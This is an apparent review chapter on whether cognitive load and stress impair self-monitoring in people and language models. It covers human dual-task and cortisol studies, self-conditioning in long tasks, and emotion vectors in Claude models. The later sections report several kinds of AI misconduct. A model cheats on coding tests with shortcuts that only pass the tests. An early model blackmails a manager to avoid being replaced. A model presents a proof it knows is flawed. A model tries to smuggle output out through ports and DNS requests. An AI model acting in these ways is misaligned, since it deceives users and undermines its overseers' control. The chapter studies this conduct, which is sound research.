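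When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, the model's rating of its own state moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, and by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. This meets the criterion of grounding, at least in part. But a rating should also track the state it names, and the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more than the probe for happiness. The models' self-ratings were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user's feelings as to their third-person ratings of the assistant.

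Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may detect the emotion a text expresses rather than a state behind it. If so, the result is worse for the ratings, because they failed to track even the tone of the preceding reply. The probe reading taken after the question may instead inflate the agreement, because the activations may already contain the number the model is about to give. The experiment also used only one wording per question and gave the models no chance to reason before answering.

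In larger models, the ratings of the four states were less correlated with one another. But they didn't reflect the model's state before the question any better, and each rating was no more specific to its own probe. The largest model had only 27 billion parameters. For much larger models, Martorell and Bianchi cite a comparison Anthropic published in June 2026, in which ratings of sentiment agreed at most moderately with emotion probes. Anthropic read those probes only after the question, so the comparison can't show whether the ratings reflected the model's state before it.

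## Overload from demanding tasks and long contexts

An air traffic controller with twelve aircraft on her screen will probably make more mistakes than one with four. She may also get worse at noticing which of her decisions were mistakes, which would make her errors both more frequent and harder to catch. Psychologists have a simple argument that load should impair self-monitoring in this way, but experiments on people have given mixed results. In language models, long tasks clearly lower accuracy, but their effect on self-assessment is much harder to establish.

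### The capacity argument

The argument is that monitoring and demanding tasks use the same limited mental resources, so a heavier task leaves less for monitoring and makes it worse. In *Monitoring accuracy suffers when working memory demands increase*, Bryce, Kattner and colleagues (2023) describe this as competition for resources. They trace it to Nelson and Narens's view of monitoring as continuous observation of one's own processing.

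*Metacognition is mentally demanding*, a conference abstract, proposes that monitoring takes effort, which people avoid by using rules of thumb. It is not obvious that monitoring uses limited resources, because confidence might be an effortless by-product of deciding: a clear signal produces a quick, easy choice and a faint one doesn't. The abstract describes this as the usual assumption. It outlines an experiment in which participants can give up part of a reward in return for less metacognitive effort. If they make that trade to avoid monitoring, then monitoring must take effort.

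Maniscalco and Lau cite evidence about the prefrontal cortex to support the premise that the task and the monitoring share resources. Disrupting part of this region with magnetic pulses makes people's confidence in visual judgments less informative without making the judgments worse. The same part becomes more active when people rearrange what they are holding in memory, and is less involved in just holding it. This suggests that the task and the monitoring share resources, but one brain region can support several abilities that don't interfere with each other.

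The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that the task and the self-monitoring together require more capacity than the person has, and that the person protects the task at the expense of the monitoring. Someone with capacity to spare would show no loss. This makes the argument hard to refute, because an experiment that finds no effect may have used too light a load.

People with better working memory also tend to monitor themselves more accurately, but this correlation doesn't show that overload impairs monitoring. Bryce and colleagues describe two other explanations. Good monitors may notice their lapses and adopt better strategies, which improves their memory scores, or people with good working memory may base their confidence on better cues. Neither explanation predicts that a person's monitoring will get worse when the load rises unpredictably during a session, so the useful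 experiments are those that vary the load within the same person.

### Sorting letters while judging a grating

Maniscalco and Lau used one task to create load and another to measure self-monitoring. On each trial, the participant saw either one letter or four for two seconds, put them in alphabetical order and remembered the result. Two patches of visual noise then appeared for 33 milliseconds, one of them containing faint stripes, called a grating. The participant chose the side with the grating and rated her confidence from 1 to 4. Finally, she answered a question about the letters, such as whether T was the third letter of the sorted string (shown as "T-3"). If the original letters were "TMLS", the answer was no, because the sorted string is "LMST".

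The experimenters ran this design twice with small changes, analysing 22 students in the first experiment and 29 in the second after excluding one outlier from each. Holding four letters in memory lowered both d′ and meta-d′. The M-ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.61 in the first experiment and from 0.68 to 0.63 in the second, but these differences were not statistically significant. On this comparison, people's confidence became less informative by about as much as their poorer perception of the grating would predict.

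The result changed when Maniscalco and Lau divided the four-letter strings by how much sorting they needed. They counted how many of the three neighbouring pairs in each string were already in alphabetical order. They classed strings with two or three such pairs as needing little reordering, and the rest as needing a lot.

| Measure | One letter | Four letters, little reordering | Four letters, much reordering |
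|---|---|---|---|
| d′, experiment 1 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| d′, experiment 2 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| Meta-d′, experiment 1 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Meta-d′, experiment 2 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio, experiment 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| M-ratio, experiment 2 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Each M-ratio is the average of individual people's ratios, so it differs somewhat from the ratio of the averages in the upper rows. In both experiments, the M-ratio dropped only when the letters needed a lot of reordering. Under Fleming and Lau's interpretation of the ratio, the share of available evidence that people failed to use in their confidence ratings rose from 26% to 46% in the first experiment and from 32% to 54% in the second.

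This looks like a loss of sensitivity rather than a change of criterion. With four badly scrambled letters, average confidence was about the same as with one letter, but it was lower for correct answers and higher for wrong ones.

The finding has some weak points. In the second experiment, each person completed only about 50 trials in each four-letter condition, so Maniscalco and Lau also pooled the data across people and resampled them 1,000 times. The difference between one letter and four badly scrambled ones disappeared or reversed in 3.9% of the samples from the first experiment and 2% of those from the second. The difference between the two kinds of four-letter string did so in 6% and 1.6%, respectively.

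The memory task also gives no independent evidence that the scrambled strings were harder, since people answered questions about them just as accurately and quickly as questions about the easier strings. People may have finished sorting before the question appeared. Most strings in the "little reordering" group still needed some sorting, because the group includes 12 of the 24 possible orders of four letters, and only one of those 12 is already alphabetical. Maniscalco and Lau expect monitoring to get steadily worse as the amount of sorting increases, so it is a little surprising that the easier strings did not impair monitoring at all.

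### Shared operations versus storage

People had four letters to store whether or not the letters were badly scrambled, so if storage were the shared resource, both kinds of string should have lowered the M-ratio. A general shortage of attention doesn't explain the result either, because it should have made the grating harder to see. The confidence rating itself hardly burdened memory, since people typically gave it less than 400 milliseconds after choosing a side, and load did not slow it down. The remaining explanation is that the work of rearranging the letters lowered the M-ratio.

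Maniscalco and Lau suggest two operations that sorting and monitoring could share. One is building a new representation from an existing one. A person sorting the letters TMLS alphabetically turns them into LMST, and to judge her own perception she may also have to represent the visual evidence in a new form. If sorting occupies this process, less of the evidence reaches the confidence rating.

The other operation is applying decision rules. A person can choose between left and right just by comparing the two sides, but to say how sure she is, she needs criteria, and setting them well requires knowing how strong and how noisy the evidence usually is. If sorting interferes with this, the criteria may shift from one trial to the next. Fleming and Lau explain that meta-d′ can't distinguish such shifts from noisier evidence, so interference with either operation could explain the fall in the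 M-ratio. Asking people whether there is a grating at all could help to separate the two. That decision also requires a criterion based on the usual strength of the signal, so if sorting disturbs criteria, it should impair the decision even before anyone asks about confidence.

### Dual tasks without a cost to monitoring

People can also monitor two tasks at once without measurable loss. Konishi, Compain and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, showed participants a cloud of 200 moving dots. Half were white, and some of these drifted together up or down. The rest were red or blue. Participants judged the direction of the white dots in some blocks of trials, whether there were more red or blue dots in others, and both in the remaining blocks. They rated their confidence after every judgment, so in the combined blocks they had two performances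 to monitor.

Across four experiments with 87 people, doing both tasks slowed answers and made people less sensitive to colour but not measurably less sensitive to direction. The M-ratio didn't fall significantly in either task. In the experimenters' statistical model, it rose from about 0.69 to 0.86 for colour and fell from about 0.67 to 0.62 for direction, a drop they could not distinguish from zero. The data on direction were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is only modest evidence that there was none.

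Nobody has a good explanation for the improvement in the colour task. Konishi and colleagues considered slower answers, higher motivation, confidence in one task spilling over into the other, more variable images and a strategy of sacrificing one task, but none explained it. They note an earlier finding that noisier sensory evidence can raise the M-ratio while lowering performance. The ratio may therefore overstate people's metacognition under load, since a fall in d′ reduces its denominator. But two other measures of metacognition also showed no impairment.

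In three of the four experiments, a program adjusted the difficulty to keep people at about 78% correct. This kept differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison of monitoring, but it may have given people easier images when they did both tasks. The fourth experiment used fixed images, but only 18 people remained after exclusions.

The dots and the letters put different demands on people. The dot display did not require them to rearrange anything in memory, so if the cost comes from shared operations, Konishi and colleagues should have found little or none. They point out that their result agrees with the absence of a cost for the easier letter strings. They also suggest that asking for confidence after every judgment may have kept people unusually aware of their performance, though a pilot in a storm gets no such prompts.

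### Later tests of load in people

A harder combination of tasks did impair metacognition. In *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm*, participants tracked a target by hand, made visual judgments and did an auditory 2-back task, comparing each item with the one two before it. About every 15 seconds they evaluated their own performance. The experimenters found that doing all three tasks together lowered metacognitive sensitivity for each, independently of the fall in performance. The 2-back task requires people to update their memory constantly, so the result fits the idea of shared operations. It fits the plain capacity argument equally well, because participants also had more to do and had to judge a whole stretch of performance instead of a single answer.

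Bryce and colleagues increased the demands of the task that people were monitoring. In their first experiment, 20 participants identified the odd shape in each of six or eight sets of three, recalled the positions of the odd shapes in order, and then rated their confidence in the recall. They measured monitoring accuracy with gamma, a correlation that is high when people are more confident on the trials they recall better. Gamma fell from 0.71 with six positions to 0.59 with eight. Monitoring was also less accurate under higher demands in the third experiment, in which people had to keep updating a list of digits in memory. But in the second experiment, gamma stayed at about 0.57 whether people recalled the last words of four sentences or six.

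Gamma doesn't correct for first-order performance, as the M-ratio is meant to, and people recalled the longer sequences less well. But worse recall alone probably doesn't explain the decline in gamma. Making the shapes harder to tell apart also lowered recall but had no overall effect on gamma, and longer word lists lowered recall without affecting gamma. The results are less useful for distinguishing storage from manipulation. In the first experiment, monitoring got worse when people had more positions to remember, even though they didn't have to reorder them. But they also had to keep judging shapes while remembering the positions, so the experiment didn't test storage alone.

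In other experiments, the effect depended on the kind of second task, or there was no effect. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, the M-ratio varied with the second task, but sensitivity in the main task did not. With two control tasks that involved judging gender, the M-ratio stayed close to its level without a second task, which suggests that judging other people's mental states caused the difference. In *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*, memory load had no significant effect on metacognitive efficiency, but average efficiency was already low, so it had little room to fall.

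In the conference poster *Temporal Error Monitoring is Robust to Working Memory Loads*, Gepes-Carroll, Weiner and Öztel (2026) report that load does not impair people's awareness of timing errors. Earlier research on timing errors used alphabetization as the second task and also found no disruption, which more directly challenges a general link between sorting and monitoring.

According to Rahnev (2025), researchers still debate how working-memory load affects metacognitive ability. He explains that load differs from ordinary task difficulty because a second task might occupy the monitoring system itself, whereas a fainter image should not change a person's underlying ability to monitor herself. The experiments so far give some support to the claim that some demanding operations on the contents of memory interfere with some confidence judgments, but not to the broader claim that any increase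 in load makes monitoring worse.

### What people know about their own overload

Even when load makes people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, they may know that they are doing worse overall. In the first two experiments by Bryce and colleagues, average confidence fell along with recall, both when the sequences got longer and when the other part of the task got harder. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that learners who feel they are working harder are less confident in their learning, and that lower confidence goes with lower results. The feeling of effort can therefore keep average confidence roughly in line with performance. It is less useful for identifying which item went wrong, because every item in a hard set may feel effortful.

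People seem to be much less aware that load slows them down. *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot* (Bryce and Bratzke, 2021) examines a gap in people's awareness of how much longer they take to respond when they do two tasks at once. Konishi and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which people who estimated their own response times also failed to notice that a second task slowed them down. For example, a driver using her phone might correctly judge that she is driving less well but not notice that she is braking later. A confidence rating would not reveal this failure, because it measures how sure someone is that an answer is right, not how long they think it took.

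### What could limit a language model

For a language model, "capacity" could mean several things, including computation. A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token passes through the same number of layers however hard the question is. To do more steps in sequence than one pass allows, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that when even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 did not write out any reasoning, they could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers in a single reply, and could not multiply two small matrices.

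Models could add many more numbers in one reply when they wrote out their reasoning. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers this way with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Sinha and colleagues also had a Gemma model produce many answers without written reasoning and took a majority vote. This used about as many tokens as written reasoning would have needed, but improved accuracy only slightly.

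Overload in people is an imperfect guide to overload in models. A person who judges her confidence while sorting letters has less mental capacity left for the judgment. A model that rates its confidence after writing its answer uses all its layers again for the rating, however difficult the answer was. Tasks can compete for computation only within one pass, for instance when the network has to work out an answer and how likely it is at the same time. This could affect confidence that researchers read from the probabilities of the answer's words, but it is a weaker reason to expect inaccurate ratings when the model states its confidence afterwards.

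The question, the model's reasoning and any checks of that reasoning literally share a finite context, so a model that checks every step has room for fewer steps. A long context can also lower accuracy well before it is full, for reasons unrelated to checking.

The model's own earlier errors are a different kind of problem. A model reads its previous output as part of the input for the next token, so a wrong answer stays in the input like any other text. This may make the model perform worse even when it has plenty of computation and context left.

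### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from that of length. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ]

Here Sₜ is the total after turn t, kₜ is the word named in that turn, and D[kₜ] is that word's number. The model didn't need to plan anything or know any facts, because the prompt supplied both the steps and the numbers.

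A low score on a long task doesn't by itself show that a model is deteriorating. If it gets each step right with a constant probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. The length at which half of all attempts contain a mistake is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps when p is 99% and about 14 when p is 95%. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each update separately. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake thus did not automatically make all later answers wrong.

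Accuracy on the individual updates still declined as the task went on. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The models could easily look up numbers or add pairs of them over long runs. Adding given numbers to a running total was harder, and looking them up while keeping the total was harder still. Similarly, in the letter experiments, updating memory did more harm than holding its contents. But the letter tasks impaired people's monitoring and not their visual judgments, whereas Sinha and colleagues measured a decline in the task itself.

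To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and tested its accuracy at turn 100. When all the previous answers were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. This decline was smaller in larger models, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too.

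Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. A text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples. It has no obvious counterpart in the dual-task experiments on people. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a task with practice.

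Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on did not show the effect. These models write out their reasoning before each answer, and their developers trained them by rewarding successful results. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking other models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training on results may weaken the models' tendency to continue the text, or removing their reasoning from earlier turns may help them approach each turn afresh.

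The thinking models may have avoided being influenced by their earlier errors by ignoring them rather than detecting them, since their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues got a similar benefit with thinking turned off by deleting all but the most recent turns from the context. Deleting earlier turns works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not for a task that depends on something from much earlier.

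These results all concern first-order performance. Sinha and colleagues didn't ask the models how confident they were or which earlier totals were wrong, so the results don't show whether calibration or metacognitive sensitivity changed along with accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 usually disowned the words that Lindsey had planted in its replies, which is a reason not to assume that self-monitoring declined too. A model might recognise a planted total as wrong if asked, yet still be influenced by it when nobody asks it to check.

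### When models have to check themselves

Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing error detection when they told models to verify their previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the new number. But they scored only the accuracy of the updates, not how many errors the models caught or how often the models mistook a correct total for an error.

Checking raised accuracy in the early turns for Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning. But the checks made each turn much longer, so the models used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it did without checking. This is an unusually concrete example of the capacity argument, since the task and the checks competed for the same space. The checks eventually made the models worse at the task, whereas in the letter experiments the task interfered with people's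 ability to monitor themselves.

The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited from the instruction. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they overthought the problem and often failed at the verification, sometimes by making arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. A check that repeats the task can fail in the same way as the task. It also gets longer as the run goes on, because the model has more numbers to add again, so the check is least reliable when the model has had the most chances to make mistakes.

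The running total is an artificial task, and errors in it are unusually easy to define because every turn has a single correct answer. To see whether something similar happens in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed attempts that other researchers had annotated. The attempts came from three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Sinha's team judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases in GAIA, a test of general assistance; 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop; and 48% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form.

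Some of these failures are direct failures of self-monitoring. In one category, agents misjudged their progress because of what they had written earlier. In another, agents correctly noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause and based later plans on it. The percentages don't separate these from cases in which earlier errors merely led to a poor plan, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks. They also didn't manipulate the agents' histories, so an agent may have repeated a mistake because it had read its earlier one or because the original cause was still present.

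## Acute stress and distress-like states

Acute stress affects the whole body and can outlast its cause, unlike the load in the previous experiments, which ended when people put the second task aside. A driver who narrowly misses a cyclist may still have a racing heart ten minutes later on an empty road. Experimenters can therefore stress people first and test their self-monitoring afterwards, with a simple task that leaves them plenty of capacity. Some of these experiments suggest that stress makes people's confidence less informative about whether they are right, even when they do the task as well as ever, but the studies are small and don't all agree.

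Language models have no stress hormones, but they have activation patterns that correspond to emotions such as desperation, and these can change what a model does. Researchers know much less about whether these patterns change how well a model judges its own work.

### How stress could affect confidence

One explanation is the effect of cortisol and catecholamines on the prefrontal cortex. Reyes and colleagues cite evidence that early in acute stress, activity falls in the parts of this region that people use to direct their attention. Vigilance and readiness for action take priority. This is useful when a car is coming, but a person has to turn her attention inward to judge how sure she is. The accuracy of such judgments depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex, where researchers expect the hormones to have some of their greatest effects.

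In a strategy game where players have to work out what the others are thinking, people who released cortisol under stress reasoned less deeply about the other players. If people judge their own minds in much the same way as they judge other people's, stress should make their confidence less accurate too.

The rival explanation is that stress fills the mind with unwanted thoughts. A student who has just given a poor speech may keep going over it, which could interfere when she tries to evaluate her answers. The difference matters in practice because she might notice these thoughts and learn to put them aside, but she probably couldn't notice a hormone acting on her brain or resist it by trying harder.

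Reyes and colleagues also suggest that stress may weaken self-monitoring by impairing working memory, which would make stress more like load. A person can choose an answer as soon as an image disappears, but to rate her confidence she has to remember the image and her answer a little longer. If stress impairs memory during that interval, people with good working memory should be better protected. Hormones, thoughts and memory could all contribute.

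### Students with high and low cortisol responses

Reyes and colleagues screened 120 Chilean students with the Trier Social Stress Test, the standard speech-and-arithmetic procedure, and measured the cortisol in their saliva. They then chose 27 students, nine each with high, medium and low cortisol ten minutes after the stressor. A year later, these students did 320 trials of a visual task. In each trial, two displays of six striped patches appeared briefly, one after the other, and one patch in one display had a higher contrast. The students said which display contained that patch, then rated their confidence by moving a slider between "guess" and "absolutely certain". Halfway through the task, an error message appeared, and the experimenter came in and told them that there was a problem with their responses.

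The students were right 83% of the time and their confidence averaged 84%, with no significant differences between the groups. But the confidence of students with a strong cortisol response was less useful for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The area under the type 2 ROC curve, which is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative, was 0.78 for low responders, 0.73 for medium responders and 0.68 for high responders.

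This looks like a loss of sensitivity without a change of criterion. Checking the high responders only for overconfidence would not have revealed the problem.

The evidence is thin, though. With nine students per group, only the difference between low and high responders was statistically significant, and small differences in accuracy or average confidence could easily have gone undetected. A bigger problem is that the experimenters measured cortisol only once, a year before they measured confidence. The high responders may have been under more stress in the second session, or they may differ in some lasting way that also affects confidence.

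Reyes and colleagues argue that stress is the better explanation. The groups had similar levels of trait anxiety, the general tendency to be anxious. In the first half of the second session, the high responders' heart rates varied more than those of the other students, and only the high responders' variability peaked around the interruption. In the first session, their cortisol was already high before the speech and returned to baseline two hours later, so just walking into a laboratory may be stressful for them. These signs make stress plausible but can't rule out every lasting difference between people.

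The students' anxiety reports did not show which of them were monitoring themselves badly. Their scores on a questionnaire about how anxious they felt at that moment rose by about 8 points during the second session, with no significant difference between the groups. The groups' scores did not differ significantly in the first session either, even though the high responders had more than twice as much cortisol in their saliva as the low responders.

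### Raising cortisol without a stressful event

*Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* reports a more direct test of the hormonal explanation. In this trial, 46 men took either 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, or a placebo. The drug impaired the men's metacognitive ability but did not affect their performance in a perceptual task or make them feel stressed.

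The experimenters decided who got the drug, so lasting differences between people are a less likely explanation than in the study of students. Worry is also an unlikely explanation, since the men had no stressful event to think about. The result suggests that cortisol alone can impair self-monitoring. Unwanted thoughts may still impair it under real stress, which gives people something to worry about and also releases catecholamines.

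### Monitoring memory after a stressor

In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) tested the same people before and after a stressor and found no average effect. The 27 participants, all assigned female at birth, looked at pairs of neutral and distressing pictures. After a ten-minute break, they saw single pictures, decided whether each was old or new, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They did this first at home and then, within about a week, at a hospital research centre right after a 12-minute stress procedure. For the stress procedure, they alternated between holding a hand in ice water and doing mental arithmetic while an assessor criticised them.

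Blood samples confirmed that the procedure caused a stress response, but participants' memory, average confidence and M-ratio showed no clear change. The 95% interval for the difference in M-ratio ran from −0.22 to 0.27, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial fall of about 0.2, the size Maniscalco and Lau found when people had to sort badly scrambled letters. It also had no comparison group that repeated the task without the stressor, so practice could have hidden some harm.

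The participants also rated how stressful, painful and unpleasant the procedure had been. Those with a higher combined rating had a lower M-ratio afterwards, by 3% to 29% per standard deviation of the rating (95% interval). When Smith and colleagues analysed the three ratings separately, only unpleasantness was clearly related to the M-ratio. The intervals for stress and pain both included zero, so the result doesn't establish that people who felt more stressed monitored themselves worse.

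The direction of the relationship is also uncertain, because the analysis used the M-ratio after the stressor rather than its change since the session at home. People who are always poor at monitoring their memory may also find ice water more unpleasant.

In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues compared 36 people who had intrusive memories of a stressful or traumatic event with 44 people who had no history of mental health problems. They found no difference in the M-ratio. This counts against a lasting effect of trauma on how well people monitor their memory. It counts only weakly against the idea that unwanted thoughts impair monitoring while they occur, because the experimenters had removed the most upsetting pictures to protect the participants and did not record whether the memories intruded during the task. In another experiment, which used the Trier test before a reading task,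 stress did not affect how well people judged their comprehension on average.

The positive results come from visual or other perceptual tasks and the null results from memory and reading, so stress may affect only some confidence judgments. But the experiments also differed in the stressor, the timing and the sex of the participants. The findings about feelings conflict too. In the perceptual experiments, the people with worse monitoring felt no more stressed than the others, whereas in *Hot metacognition* poorer monitoring was related only to participants' ratings of the procedure. The best-supported claim is only that a rise in cortisol can make confidence in perceptual decisions less informative.

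### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can look in a language model's activations for something that plays a part similar to that of cortisol in human stress. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for emotion vectors, which are directions in those activations that correspond to emotion concepts. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They used 1,000 stories per emotion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion.

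To test whether a vector derived in this way responds only to emotional words, the researchers wrote messages in which a user says how much of the painkiller Tylenol he has taken and asks for advice. The messages differed only in the dose, which ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the model must have used its meaning.

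This doesn't show that the model was afraid. The vectors also respond to the emotions of other people and fictional characters. Anthropic calls them "local" because they represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, rather than continuously tracking any mood of its own. While the model writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent her grief, and when the story ends they may go back to representing emotions relevant to the assistant's own situation.

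Load and these distress-like patterns can occur together. Deep into a coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model detected that it was using up its remaining tokens. We would describe a person in this state as both short of capacity and stressed about it. In the model, the connection may just reflect patterns learned from human writing, where characters who run out of time or money are often desperate.

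### Desperation and cheating on coding tests

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The shortcut passed the tests but did not do what the user had asked for.

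The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and was highest when the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. The vector might only reflect a situation in which cheating is likely, so the researchers also added emotion vectors to the activations, as in concept injection. Across a set of similar tasks, adding "desperate" made the model cheat more often and adding "calm" made it cheat less.

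The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to the causes of its behavior. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters, including the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" When they added "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning seemed composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion, so someone reading it for signs of distress would have missed these cases.

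Negative emotions don't always make behaviour worse. In another test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as a company's email assistant and learned that a manager who was about to replace it was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs, although Anthropic says the released version rarely does this. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. But reducing "nervous" also raised the rate, as if nervousness had been holding the model back. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail too, while a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

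None of this is clearly a failure of self-monitoring. A model that submits a shortcut may not have noticed that it fails on other lists, or it may have noticed and either lowered its standard for an acceptable answer or kept that standard and submitted the shortcut anyway. The outburst about cheating suggests that the model had noticed something, at least in that run. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have needed to ask the model how likely its solution was to do what the user wanted, and compare its answers with and without the added vector. The experiments show that the "desperate" vector affects what the model does, but not that it makes the model worse at telling good work from bad.

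### Long failures in Claude Mythos Preview

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports similar patterns that arose without anyone adding a vector. When the model repeatedly failed at a task, the activation of vectors such as "desperate" and "frustrated" often rose, and its reasoning often went in circles. In some cases, the rise came before a problem such as cheating on a test.

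In one run, the task was to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved as stated. The model quickly noticed that the problem left out necessary information but tried to prove the inequality anyway. The "desperate" vector climbed and stayed high while the model said it was giving up, kept going, and wrote "I'm stuck" several times. The vector dropped when the model decided to prove only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model then reworked this approach 56 times, and "desperate" spiked again when it briefly doubted the approach would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose, and the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

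The end of this run matters more for self-monitoring than the spikes do. The model had correctly identified the flaw in the problem at the start, but its final confidence did not reflect this. The "desperate" vector was lower once the model had settled on a bad answer than when it was still struggling with the real question. A low reading is therefore not evidence that the work is sound, and the vector may be high when the model's doubts are justified.

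In another run, the model had to answer a simple question with a tool for running commands, but the tool was broken and returned nothing. The model tried 847 times. The "frustrated" vector peaked during the first dozen or so failures, while "desperate" rose gradually. As its attempts became more elaborate, the model tried to get the output out through file names, network ports and requests to the internet's address system, and wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Towards the end, the "sorry" vector rose as the model wrote and rewrote an apology for being unable to answer.

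The outcome here was more honest than the false proof, because the model admitted that it had no answer. Its mistake was to keep trying, and distress is only one possible reason for that. Another is the tendency that Sinha and colleagues described, since the most likely continuation of a text with hundreds of attempts is another attempt. In that case, the vector might have risen because the text looked increasingly desperate, without causing the persistence. Anthropic did not add or remove vectors in these two runs, so they can't show which explanation is right. Anthropic also selected these runs for its report, so they don't show how often a model behaves like this.

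### Injected pain, sadness and fear

If a distress-like state can change a model's behaviour without showing in its text, the model might still report it when asked. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 32B). Earlier research had found a "pain direction" that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara added this direction, or one for sadness or fear, while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. He then asked the model whether anything had changed and, if so, whether it was pain, sadness, fear, something unemotional or nothing.

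A model could also guess the emotion from the answer it had just written, since the injection often changed the wording. Ferrara therefore repeated the question with the same altered text but without the altered activations. He compared the two kinds of report in the two smaller models, one of which was a version of Qwen that other researchers had trained out of its habit of denying feelings. The comparison covered 108 combinations of model, emotion, injection strength and question wording. In 106 of them, there was no trial in which the model named the right emotion with the altered activations but not from the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter model did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials.

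In that experiment, the injection stopped before the question, but in another it continued through the question and the reply. The table shows the results for pain in the unmodified models. The high strength is two and a half times the standard strength. The last row comes from the experiment in which the injection stopped before the question.

| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
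| Model says it is in pain, standard strength | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model says it is in pain, high strength | 37.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Same model finds pain in a neutral passage, high strength | 38.3% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Undisturbed model finds pain in the altered answers, high strength | 24.2% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Probe distinguishes pain from sadness | 100% | 99–100% | 100% |

Under the same injection that produced its 37.8%, Llama was just as likely to find pain in a neutral passage that someone else had written about an everyday subject. This suggests that the 37.8% does not reflect successful self-report. The injection seems to have affected everything the model wrote, including its answer about itself. People in pain can usually still tell that a neutral text, such as a shopping list, does not express pain.

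The models named sadness and fear more often than pain when reporting on themselves. At the high strength, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of its judgments of the neutral passage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 15.8% and zero for fear, and 43.9% and 28.3% for sadness. But in most comparisons for these two emotions, the models did not name the injected emotion significantly more often about themselves than about the passage. "Almost never" is accurate for pain and for questions asked after the injection has stopped, but too strong for fear and sadness during a strong injection.

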